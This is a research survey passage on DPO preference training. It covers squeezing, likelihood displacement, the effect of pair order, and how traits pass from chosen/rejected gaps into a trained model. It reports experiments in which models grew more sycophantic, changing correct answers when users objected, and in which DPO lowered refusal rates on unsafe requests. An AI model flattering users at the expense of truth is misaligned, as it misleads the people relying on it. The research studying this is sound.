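| A | 60% | 70.8% | 45.4% |
| B | 25% | 20.8% | 36.2% |
| C | 10% | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| D | 5% | 1.3% | 5.9% |

Pushing down the unlikely token D raises only A's probability. A gains almost three times as much as D loses, because B and C lose probability too. Pushing down A instead raises all the others. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this concentration of probability on the model's most likely output the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves that the most probable output other than the one pushed down always gains. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), pushing down the rejected response does damage mainly once that response is already very unlikely. Suppressing it further then teaches the model little but still moves probability among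 the other responses.

Squeezing could improve a model without any information about quality. If A, the model's most likely answer, is right, pushing down B, C or D makes the model more accurate, much as sampling at a lower temperature would, but if A is wrong, the same push makes the model more likely to repeat the error.

DPO's upward push on the chosen response limits this effect. At the first token where the two responses differ, both pushes act on the same set of probabilities. The upward push on the chosen token lowers the score of every other token $k$ by $\eta p_k$, and the downward push on the rejected token raises the scores of the other tokens by the same amounts. These changes cancel, so only the scores of the chosen and rejected tokens change. The chosen token's probability would therefore always rise if each score could move independently, but scores in a neural network can't.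 After that token, the two responses have different contexts, so nothing offsets the downward push on the rest of the rejected response.

### Evidence that the push helps

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of why pushing responses down matters. In one artificial task, a model wrote ten-token sequences and received a known reward. Training only on the best of several responses produced lower rewards than IPO, which also pushes responses down. Adding a downward push on the rejected responses closed most of the difference.

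They then trained language models to prefer responses of a certain length. When shorter responses were better, DPO shortened the model's responses much more than SFT on the chosen responses did. When the best length was the average length in the data, about 203, the two methods did equally well. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that pushing responses down helps most when good responses are ones the model rarely writes. DPO also beat SFT with Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback.

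They explain the advantage by a difference between "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" training. Let $q$ be the ideal distribution over responses and $p$ the model's current one. Imitation of responses from $q$ minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. One step changes a response's raw score by

$$\eta\,(q - p) \quad\text{for imitation}, \qquad \eta\, p\left(\log\frac{q}{p} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right) \quad\text{for mode-seeking}$$

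An example with $\eta = 1$ shows the difference.

| Response | Ideal | Current | Imitation step | Mode-seeking step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, fairly common | 45% | 30% | +0.15 | +0.42 |
| Good, rare | 45% | 5% | +0.40 | +0.16 |
| Bad | 10% | 65% | −0.55 | −0.58 |

Mode-seeking training replaces bad responses with good ones more quickly than imitation does, because it reinforces good responses that the model already produces fairly often, while imitation concentrates on good responses that the model rarely produces.

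DPO doesn't minimise $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, but Tajwar and colleagues argue that pushing down the rejected response has a similar effect, because the responses that the model already makes most likely gain the most probability. They also prove that this push makes the chosen response's probability rise faster if the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities point in opposite directions on average. Two flawed responses that share much of their wording are unlikely to meet that condition.

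Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated the upward and downward pushes during DPO training on UltraFeedback. They took the final model's answers to new prompts and calculated whether each push, at earlier stages of training, moved the model towards or away from those answers. On prompts similar to the training prompts, the upward push accounted for most of the movement towards the final answers. On prompts from HH-RLHF, the upward push moved the model towards the final answers early in training while the downward push moved it away, and these effects later reversed.

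Moving towards the final answers isn't the same as improving, so Wang and colleagues also removed each push during the stage when it moved the model away from those answers. Removing the downward push early or the upward push late lowered the model's win rate, so neither push could replace the other.

In these experiments the chosen response was normally the better one, so the results support pushing down worse responses. They don't show that pushing down either response in the pair would work.

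### When both responses become less likely

Tajwar and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen response rose when they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. When they trained the smaller Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm, the probabilities of both responses fell. They suggest that the results differed because the UltraFeedback responses came from models of different ability and so were easier to tell apart, and because Mistral had enough capacity to raise the probability of one response while lowering that of the other.

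Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe a sequence that can lead to this likelihood displacement. The rejected response falls quickly, training then does little except suppress it, and finally the chosen response falls too while responses outside the data gain. They derive the imbalance by differentiating the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_l}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

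Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. If these are 1% and 0.01%, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected one. However, this ratio overstates the imbalance during training, because a network adjusts raw scores, not probabilities, and DPO weights the two log-probabilities equally. A smaller imbalance comes from the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is a token's probability. A chosen token with a probability of 90% gets an upward push of 0.1, while a rejected token with a probability of 1% gets a downward push of 0.99.

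Yan and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in training. The chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it to the two unseen ones. The effect was mild when all the responses in the pairs started out fairly likely, as they do when the model being trained writes them (on-policy responses).

They then trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics with four kinds of pair. The chosen solution was either the model's own best attempt or the dataset's reference solution. The rejected one was either the model's own worst attempt or a solution by Qwen1.5 7B. The table shows the percentage of test answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks.

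| Chosen | Rejected | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Own | Own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Reference | Own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Own | Qwen's | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Reference | Qwen's | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The chosen solution was probably better in most pairs of every kind, yet the 13B model got worse whenever the rejected solution came from Qwen. A correct order is therefore not enough, and lowering the probability of solutions that a model wouldn't write can harm it. But off-policy pairs are not always harmful. The 33B model improved on pairs in which it wrote neither solution, and Geng and colleagues' student gained 6.2 points from pairs written entirely by other models.

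Whether displacement does harm depends on which responses gain probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but other forms of the same word gained, such as lowercase "yes", which Razin and colleagues call benign. When OLMo 1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the words that gained.

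Their explanation is geometric. A language model scores each possible next word by comparing the word's vector $W_z$ with an internal vector for the text so far. Training on one pair moves the internal vector along $W_w - W_l$, the difference between the chosen and rejected words' vectors. The score of another word $z$ then changes in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$$

Suppose the first number in each vector measures how negative a word is and the second how plain it is. Let "No" be $(1, 1)$, "Never" $(1.5, 0)$ and "Yes" $(-1, 1)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(-0.5, 1)$, which points towards less negative and plainer words. Moving the internal vector in this direction raises the score of "Yes" by 1.5 and that of "No" by only 0.5. The word vectors also change during training, which directly favours "No", but this effect may be too weak to offset the gain for "Yes".

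For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the internal vectors at each position to get $H_w$ for the chosen response and $H_l$ for the rejected one. They measure how similar the two are by

$$H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, sorted by this score. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, though in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response in a pair into the other didn't predict the drop in probability.

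The damage was clearest in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B write two responses to each unsafe request, then trained each model to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the preferred one. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training lowered the probability of refusals that the models already wrote and raised the probability of compliant responses.

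The order within these similar pairs made little difference, since choosing at random between two responses of the same type gave similar results. Refusal rates also fell when the models trained only on pairs of compliant responses. Making two bad responses less likely therefore doesn't guarantee that good ones become more likely.

Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar, after adjusting for length, prevented the damage. Adding an SFT term also prevented it but raised refusal rates less. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may usually be harmless in that setting. The model can lose some wordings of a good answer without losing the ability to give one. The risk is greater when both responses contain the same good behaviour, which may also be why Geng and colleagues' student got worse on pairs written entirely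 by much stronger models.

### Training on correct and incorrect solutions

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether order matters. Their student was Nemotron-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering. They first checked whether it could learn from pairs of solutions written by weaker models. For problems from OpenR1-Math, they used solutions from s1-7B as the chosen responses and solutions from the smaller s1-3B as the rejected ones, without checking the answers. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, s1-7B scores 51.4, s1-3B 34.7 and the student 71.1.

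SFT on s1-7B's solutions made the student worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it. The gain was similar to that from DPO on correct and incorrect solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions also improved the student. The first of these results repeats Geng and colleagues' main result for long reasoning, but Lee and colleagues didn't reverse the pairs, so it doesn't separate the effect of their order from the effect of pushing responses down.

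When stronger models replaced s1-7B, the student's gains were in science and coding, and Lee and colleagues attribute these to the widening quality gap. But the gap in GPT-OSS-120b's ratings of how well each step follows from the last was already 2.01 when the student itself, Nemotron-8B, wrote the chosen solutions, and only 2.08 when the 49B model wrote them. Any further gains between those two models probably have another cause, such as the 49B model's much greater skill at science and coding.

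The correct and incorrect solutions in the four combinations came from Nemotron-4B, whose mathematics average of 70.5 is close to the student's. Science scores in the table are averages over two benchmarks.

| Chosen over rejected | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 71.1 | 56.65 |
| Correct over incorrect | 73.0 | 57.26 |
| Correct over correct | 71.9 to 73.0 | 56.72 |
| Incorrect over incorrect | 71.9 | 57.09 |
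| Incorrect over correct | 71.9 to 73.0 | 56.63 |

Pairs with a correct response preferred over an incorrect one gave the best results in both subjects. In mathematics, pairs of two incorrect responses gave the worst results. In science, those pairs came second, and the reversed pairs (incorrect preferred over correct) came last, with no gain over the untrained student. The ranking changes so much between subjects that it may be partly due to chance.

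On science, the content of the rejected solution seems to have mattered more than that of the chosen one. Replacing a correct rejected solution with an incorrect one added about half a point, while replacing an incorrect chosen solution with a correct one added about 0.1. Pan and colleagues found that the chosen response mattered more, but the differences here are very small. If they are real, pushing down a wrong solution improves science scores more than pushing down a correct one, so the gain depends on what is pushed down.

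To test whether the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, Lee and colleagues selected pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B solutions with large gaps on one of GPT-OSS-120b's five ratings. On the four harder mathematics benchmarks, training on all 16,500 pairs raised the student from 56.4% to about 60%. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap on a given rating came within 0.65 points of that. Selecting pairs by how well the steps followed from one another worked most reliably across subjects and sample sizes. The smaller sets may have done well partly because DPO needs few pairs however they are chosen, which training on random subsets of 5,000 would test.

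But reasoning quality alone can't explain the results of the four combinations. Whichever solutions were better reasoned on average, one of the two orders trained the student to prefer worse reasoning. That run should have lowered the mathematics score, unless the solutions differed between the two datasets or something else raised the score.

### Comparing the reversed pairs

A simple calculation separates the two influences. Suppose DPO changes a score by $c$ whatever the order of the pairs, and that the right order adds $d$ while the reversed order subtracts it. The gains are then

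$$\text{right order} = c + d, \qquad \text{reversed order} = c - d$$

$c$ is half the sum of the two gains, and $d$ is half their difference. The table shows both values for Lee and colleagues' results and for the run in which Geng and colleagues trained an 8B model on its own responses and those of a 3B model.

| Experiment | Right order | Reversed | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, eight benchmarks | +0.4 | −0.7 | −0.15 | 0.55 |
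| Lee and colleagues, mathematics | +1.9 | +0.8 to +1.9 | 1.35 to 1.9 | 0 to 0.55 |
| Lee and colleagues, science | +0.61 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The effect of order could be about the same size in all three cases. The results differ mainly in $c$, which is large only for mathematics. The two groups may therefore agree that order has a modest effect, even though reversing the pairs removed the gain in only one of the two experiments.

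Correctness is also a weak measure of which solution is better. One model wrote both solutions in each of Lee and colleagues' pairs, so the two probably had similar style and methods. A long solution can be sound until an error near the end, and a correct answer can follow from poor reasoning. Reversing such pairs may therefore reverse only a small difference in quality. Geng and colleagues' pairs came from two models of different ability, which should make their order more informative.

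This would explain a small $d$ but not a large $c$. Squeezing could cause a large $c$. Lee and colleagues sampled test answers at a temperature of 0.7, so a model that puts more probability on its most likely answers could score higher without learning any new mathematics. Testing the untrained student at lower temperatures would show how much it could gain this way.

Chance could also account for some of $c$. Two of the seven mathematics benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each. Even with 16 answers per problem, random sampling can give each AIME score a standard error of up to about 2.3 points. These two benchmarks alone can give the seven-benchmark average a standard error of nearly half a point. The other benchmarks and randomness in training add to that error.

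Lee and colleagues also kept the best-performing checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from just before training converged. If they judged checkpoints on the test benchmarks, this would inflate the scores. The best of five equally good checkpoints, each measured with an independent error of half a point, would appear about 0.6 points better than it is, while the smallest gain in mathematics was 0.8 points. All four gains also depend on the same baseline score for the untrained student, so if that score was too low by chance, all four gains would be too high.

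### Controls that would settle the question

The most useful addition would be a run that picks the chosen response in each pair at random. The effect of order then averages out, so the remaining gain estimates $c$ directly. If randomly ordered pairs help as much as correctly ordered ones, the model isn't learning which response is better.

Pairs whose two responses are equal in quality would help identify the cause of such a gain. Some pairs should contain two good responses and others two poor ones, all written by the same models. If DPO helps by removing poor responses, the poor pairs should work better than the good ones. If it helps by squeezing, the gain should depend mainly on how likely the student was to write the rejected responses. Separate runs with only the upward or only the downward push would test this further, and measuring the probabilities of other responses would show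 which ones became more likely.

The data should also compare different kinds of response about equally often. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The model has only one parameter, so it can't raise the middle response without lowering the best one. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the middle and worst responses, the best response ended up the least likely of the three after DPO, at 21%. With ten comparisons of each pair, it became the most likely, at 48%. So a poor result from correctly ordered pairs doesn't prove that order is irrelevant.

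Every version needs several training runs with different random seeds, and a rule for choosing checkpoints that doesn't use the test questions. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of half a point, about four runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.1 points, which is the difference between Lee and colleagues' best and worst mathematics scores. Detecting a difference of half a point would take about 16 runs of each.

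## Biases that the gap passes on to the trained model

If a model learns from the order of its pairs, errors that both responses share mostly cancel, but anything more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones becomes part of the training signal. A consistent difference in tone, formatting or willingness to agree with the user affects training in the same way as a difference in quality.

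### Quality and style in one update

Suppose one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. The first is correct 60% of the time and uses bullet points in 80% of its responses. The second is correct 45% of the time and uses bullet points in 30%. Take a simple reward with one weight for correctness and another for bullet points, both starting at zero. The first DPO step moves the weights in the direction of the average difference between the two models:

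$$v = (0.60 - 0.45,\; 0.80 - 0.30) = (0.15,\; 0.50)$$

The weight for bullet points grows more than three times as fast as the weight for correctness.

The formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss gives the result of long training. If correctness and bullet-point use are independent, the formula multiplies the student's odds of each by the ratio of the two models' odds, raised to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, a student that starts out correct 70% of the time and uses bullet points half the time ends up correct 81% of the time and using bullet points 90% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, these figures are 89% and 99%. Real students probably gain less in correctness than this, because a preference for correct answers doesn't supply the knowledge needed to give them, while bullet points are easy to add.

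An unwanted difference also limits how far training can usefully go. Suppose that moving a distance $t$ along $v$ adds $0.15t$ to a model's score through better answers but subtracts $(0.5t)^2$ through excessive formatting. The net gain peaks at 0.0225 when $t = 0.3$ and becomes a loss beyond $t = 0.6$. If the difference in style were half as large, the peak gain would be four times as large.

### The same responses with different labels

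Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, compared two ways of labelling the same responses. For each of 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected one response from Gemma 2 9B and one from the weaker Mistral 7B. One dataset always marked Gemma's response as chosen. In the other, a reward model picked the better response, which was Gemma's about 70% of the time. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses a language model as a judge.

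| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 8.9 | 23.3 |
| DPO, reward model's labels | 11.5 | 10.6 | 22.2 |
| DPO, Gemma always chosen | 9.0 | 6.7 | 18.6 |

After training on pairs in which Gemma's response was always the chosen one, the student used more emojis. Five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most belonged to emojis, and most of the others were marks for bold text and lists. Many of the same marks were more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. The reward model disagreed with the fixed order in about 30% of pairs, so order noise could account for some of the harm.

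In another test, the chosen responses were human solutions to GSM8K problems and the rejected ones were the student's own. After training, the student's accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and it began to repeat sentences full of meaningless calculations. The human solutions contained more digits than the student's, and training increased the number of digits in the student's answers.

To find pairs with fewer unwanted differences, Huang and Goyal divide the difference in reward by a measure of how much the two responses differ overall:

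$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - \tfrac12}{e + p + 1}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, $e$ is the number of token edits that separate the responses, and $p$ is the difference between the responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. For each prompt, they then picked the pair with the highest value from several Gemma and Mistral responses. Llama 2's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 16.8%, against 16.2% when they picked pairs by reward difference alone. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 24.5% and 21.7%. Picking the most similar pairs while ignoring reward worked much worse, since it also removed the useful differences.

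### Sycophancy from neutral data

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth, can spread through data that seem to contain none of it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy with two-turn conversations in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. A model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU. The user then objects, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or saying that a textbook disagrees. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones, averaged over 11 objections and 1,000 questions that every model in the study had answered correctly at first.

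The 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model had a rate of 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. In nearly half of its DPO pairs, the chosen response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. Most of the other pairs contained responses from a pool of 23 models, judged by GPT-4.1. DPO on only the pairs from the two Qwen models gave a rate of 38.1%, while DPO on only the judged pairs gave 21.1%.

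Blank and colleagues then trained the same SFT model on other fixed pairs of models, using the same prompts. The table shows some of the results, all in per cent.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's rate | Rejected model's rate | Student's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 6.7 | 0.6 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
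| Llama 3.1 8B over Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9 | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | 0.6 |

Qwen3 4B was less sycophantic than the student, yet training the student to prefer its responses over Qwen3 0.6B's more than doubled the student's rate of sycophancy. OLMo 2 32B was more than twice as sycophantic as the student, but training the student to prefer its responses over those of an even more sycophantic model had almost no effect. The student's sycophancy therefore changed according to the difference between the two models and could go beyond the level of either, as the use of section headings did in Geng and colleagues' student.

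Across all the pairs, the best predictor of the student's sycophancy rate that Blank and colleagues report is $\ln(s_w/s_l)$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the rates of the chosen and rejected models. It accounts for 76% of the variation. They derive it from DPO's implicit reward, which should approach the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to a response, provided the same two models supply every pair. However, the derivation applies to responses to the training prompts, almost none of which contained an objection to a factual answer, so it motivates the measure but doesn't prove that the trait must transfer.

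The difference in sycophancy may not be the whole cause either. It correctly predicts whether the student's rate rose or fell in 14 of the 16 runs with fixed pairs, but so does the difference in model size. The two runs that sycophancy mispredicts both involve Qwen3 14B and 4B, and the two that size mispredicts both involve the OLMo 2 models. The two explanations are hard to separate because most of the larger models in the study were also more sycophantic.

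Swapping the original Qwen pair cut the student's sycophancy rate to 0.6%, but it also lowered the student's accuracy on the full MMLU test from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because 21% of its answers contained no readable choice. With the pair in its usual order, accuracy rose slightly to 57.7% while sycophancy tripled, so a developer who looked only at MMLU would miss the increase in sycophancy.

Removing suspicious examples didn't solve the problem. Only 4% of examples in the full dataset had several turns, and only 11 included a factual correction by the user. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's opinion in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response endorsed a user's false belief, it was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues also removed up to 60,000 pairs whose internal representations best matched the change in behaviour, with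 little effect. Yet the rate rose steadily with the number of randomly selected Qwen pairs, from 14.3% with 10,000 to 33.0% with 100,000. They conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

It is not known which feature of the training data carries the trait. One possibility is that the larger Qwen model follows requests more closely, and the student extends this to objections. The effect also depends on the kind of objection. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the student already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, so training could not raise the rate much. Tülu 3 8B started lower with these objections, at 71.4%, and its rate fell to 59.7% after DPO on the Qwen pair. With objections that named no answer, its rate rose from 11.4% to 27.0%, whereas training on Tülu's original preference data lowered it to 7.0%.

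SFT on the chosen responses of the full Olmo dataset raised the sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other preference losses gave rates between 32.4% and 44.5%. ORPO, which includes the SFT loss, gave 44.1%, so adding imitation to preference training didn't prevent the transfer.

### One pair of models against many

Curci and colleagues examined whether such differences also reduce ordinary benchmark gains. They took a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, in which a language-model judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of a fixed pair of models, always marking the larger model's response as preferred. They tested five such pairs on four student models and reported the change in average score across seven benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and instruction following.

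They also made two mixed datasets without a judge. The first drew on seven models from the fixed pairs. The second used nine models of varied ability, and the models' benchmark scores determined which response was chosen. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Student | Original data, with judge | Fixed pairs, average | Seven models, no judge | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
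| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

Two other students, trained on responses from only one fixed pair of models, also did worse than with the original data. Qwen1.5 7B lost 2.99 points when trained to prefer Qwen3 4B's responses over Qwen3 0.6B's, but gained 1.14 points with the original data. Aya 23 8B gained 0.76 points with the fixed pair and 1.77 with the original data.

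To test whether the prompts had suited these students badly, Curci and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B, the model the dataset was made for. The original data again helped far more than the fixed pairs, none of which raised the model's average score by more than 0.67 points, so a mismatch between prompts and student can't explain the result. The test doesn't separate the effect of using many sources from the effect of the judge, because the original data had both.

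Their explanation is that a fixed pair lets the student identify the chosen response by features unrelated to quality. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs to which the student gives a positive reward gap, was about 27% higher on fixed-pair data even though the benchmark gains were smaller. In the Qwen pairs, the chosen response was longer about 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length difference, but their chosen and rejected responses still differed in formatting. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier using only 11 formatting features, such as bold text and the marks around final answers, separated the two sides of one OLMo 2 pair with a score of 83%, where 50% would mean guessing, and separated those of another pair perfectly.

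Using several sources should weaken such clues because their differences partly cancel. Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points 50 percentage points more often than the rejected one in a third of the data, 30 points less often in another third, and 10 points more often in the rest. The average difference is 10 points, so bullet points identify the chosen response only 55% of the time, compared with 75% in the first third alone. But the differences must cancel within each type of prompt. If bullet points are more common in chosen responses for mathematics and in rejected responses for coding, the overall difference may be zero while a student can still use the clue in both subjects.

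The results only partly support this explanation. Curci and colleagues didn't retrain on a dataset with the formatting differences removed, so they haven't shown that those differences caused the weak gains. Averaged over the four students, mixing seven models closed about 11% of the distance between the fixed pairs and the original data. The nine-model dataset closed about 28%, but it also changed which models wrote the responses. Much of its benefit came from IFEval. Qwen1.5 4B, for example, gained 9.11 points there but lost 3.11 on GSM8K. Most of the original data's advantage may therefore come from the judge.

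Mixing also can't cancel a trait that most strong models share. Even the judged pairs raised sycophancy from 12.5% to 21.1%. Blank and colleagues suggest that this happened because more capable models tend to be more sycophantic and a judge picks their responses more often.

### Pairs that transfer well

Some fixed pairs help. Geng and colleagues' best pair, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, helped both Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Curci and colleagues didn't test that pair, and their OLMo 2 student had only 1B parameters. Even in their experiments, one fixed pair beat the judged data. Mistral 7B gained 0.80 points from Gemma 2 27B over 9B, compared with 0.52 from the original data. But a gain with one student is weak evidence that the pair will help another.

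Mixing sources isn't always better. In the experiments of *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, training on several pairs together did worse than training on the best pair alone.

A pair can produce good benchmark results and still be biased, because quality and an unwanted trait can transfer together. Lee and colleagues recommend maximizing the difference in ability between the two sources, since this improved their student's results in science and coding. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, widening that difference also increased sycophancy. With Qwen3 32B as the chosen model, the student's sycophancy rate was 15.8% when the rejected model was the 14B, 29.8% with the 4B and 38.1% with the 0.6B.

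### Copied traits and amplified traits

Imitation also passes on biases. It moves the student towards the rate at which a trait occurs in the target responses, regardless of how often other models show the trait. DPO instead changes the student's rate according to the ratio of the trait's rates in the chosen and rejected responses. The table applies the formula for the best DPO model, with $\beta = 1$, to a student that shows a trait in 20% of its responses. The calculation assumes that the trait is independent of everything else and that imitation fits its targets perfectly.

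| Trait in chosen responses | Trait in rejected responses | Student after imitation | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 27% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 73% |

Imitation is riskier than DPO when the chosen and rejected sources share a bias. For example, two models from one family may give the same false answer or write in the same wordy style. Imitation passes these flaws on to the trained model, while DPO largely does not. DPO can reduce a bias if the rejected source has more of it, as in the second row.

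Preference training is riskier than imitation when the sources differ consistently in a trait, even one that is rare in both. In the last row, nine out of ten chosen responses don't have the trait, so a developer who read a few dozen might see little wrong. Imitating them would make the trait less common in the student, while DPO makes it the student's usual behaviour. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens the effect. Checking the chosen source is enough for imitation, but DPO requires measuring the trait in both sources. Blank and colleagues therefore suggest pairing models with similar rates of sycophancy, or having a judge choose from a large pool of models.

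The two methods could also diverge over repeated rounds, in which each new model learns from the last one's outputs. A model that perfectly imitates its predecessor shows a trait at the same rate. If users favour the trait and each round of preference training multiplies its odds by 1.5, it rises from 10% of responses to 46% in five rounds. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes this compounding as a plausible way for sycophancy, optimism or emotional warmth to grow across model generations. It found that such growth was rare in tests of fine-tuning without preference pairs. The growth could stop without intervention if users came to dislike stronger forms of the trait.

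## Training methods that use both signals

Imitation and preference training pass on different errors, so it makes sense to combine them. Some methods use the difference between two models to produce better targets for imitation, and others add an imitation loss to the preference loss. To help separate the contributions of the two signals, researchers can remove one part of a method and measure how the rest performs.

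### Better targets for imitation

Iterative label refinement, the method of Ye and colleagues, uses comparisons to decide which responses a model imitates. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* uses a difference between models to write the responses. It takes two versions of a weak model, from before and after preference training, and generates text by contrastive decoding between them. With $\pi_b$ for the version before and $\pi_a$ for the version after, each candidate for the next token gets the score

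$$(1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b} + \alpha\log\pi_a$$

The first term is the token's share of the implicit reward, apart from the factor $\beta$, because $\pi_b$ was the reference model when DPO produced $\pi_a$. A response made of high-scoring tokens therefore tends to have a high implicit reward. At $\alpha = 1$ the method reduces to ordinary decoding. The table gives an invented example with $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used for the Qwen models. The last column is the score without the logarithm.

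| Next token | Before DPO | After DPO | $\pi_a/\sqrt{\pi_b}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 0.65 |
| B | 20% | 40% | 0.89 |
| C | 0.01% | 1% | 1.00 |

Ordinary greedy decoding would pick A. Contrastive decoding ranks B above A because DPO doubled B's probability. C scores higher still, but only because its probability before DPO was close to zero. The method therefore excludes C by dropping any token that is less than a tenth as likely as the top token after DPO.

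The experiments used greedy decoding, where giving the ratio more weight never leads to a token with a lower ratio at a given position. This need not hold for random sampling, despite the paper's proof. For example, if DPO raises the probability of one of two tokens from 60% to 80%, sampling from the ratio alone picks that token 73% of the time, less often than sampling from the DPO model.

The student then trains with SFT on the contrastive responses. Next, it samples its own response to each prompt and trains with DPO to prefer the contrastive response over its own. The table shows the average of four win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The weak model was Qwen2.5 3B for the Qwen student and Llama 3.2 3B for the Llama student.

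| Training of the student | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| SFT on the weak model's responses from before DPO | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| SFT on the weak model's responses from after DPO | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| SFT on contrastive responses | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| SFT on contrastive responses, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Qwen2.5 7B gained 17.5 points, 12.8 of them from the SFT stage. SFT on the aligned weak model's ordinary responses added only 0.7, so cleaner targets account for most of the gain. Scores ranged from 23.4 to 48.0 when the same imitation loss was applied to three sets of targets from one small model. Some of the harm that other experiments attribute to imitation may therefore come from how the weak model generated its responses.

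The teacher, Qwen2.5 3B, was small but not weak on these benchmarks. After DPO, it averaged 37.8, more than the untrained 7B student. An outside 8B reward model ranked the responses for the teacher's DPO training, so the comparisons were probably more reliable than a weak supervisor's.

Part of the gain seems to come from longer responses. On AlpacaEval 2, the Qwen student's raw win rate rose from 30.2% to 51.9%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose only from 32.3% to 43.0%. On seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, the final student, trained with contrastive targets, stayed within a point of its original scores, while SFT on ordinary weak responses lowered all seven scores, by up to 5.3 points.

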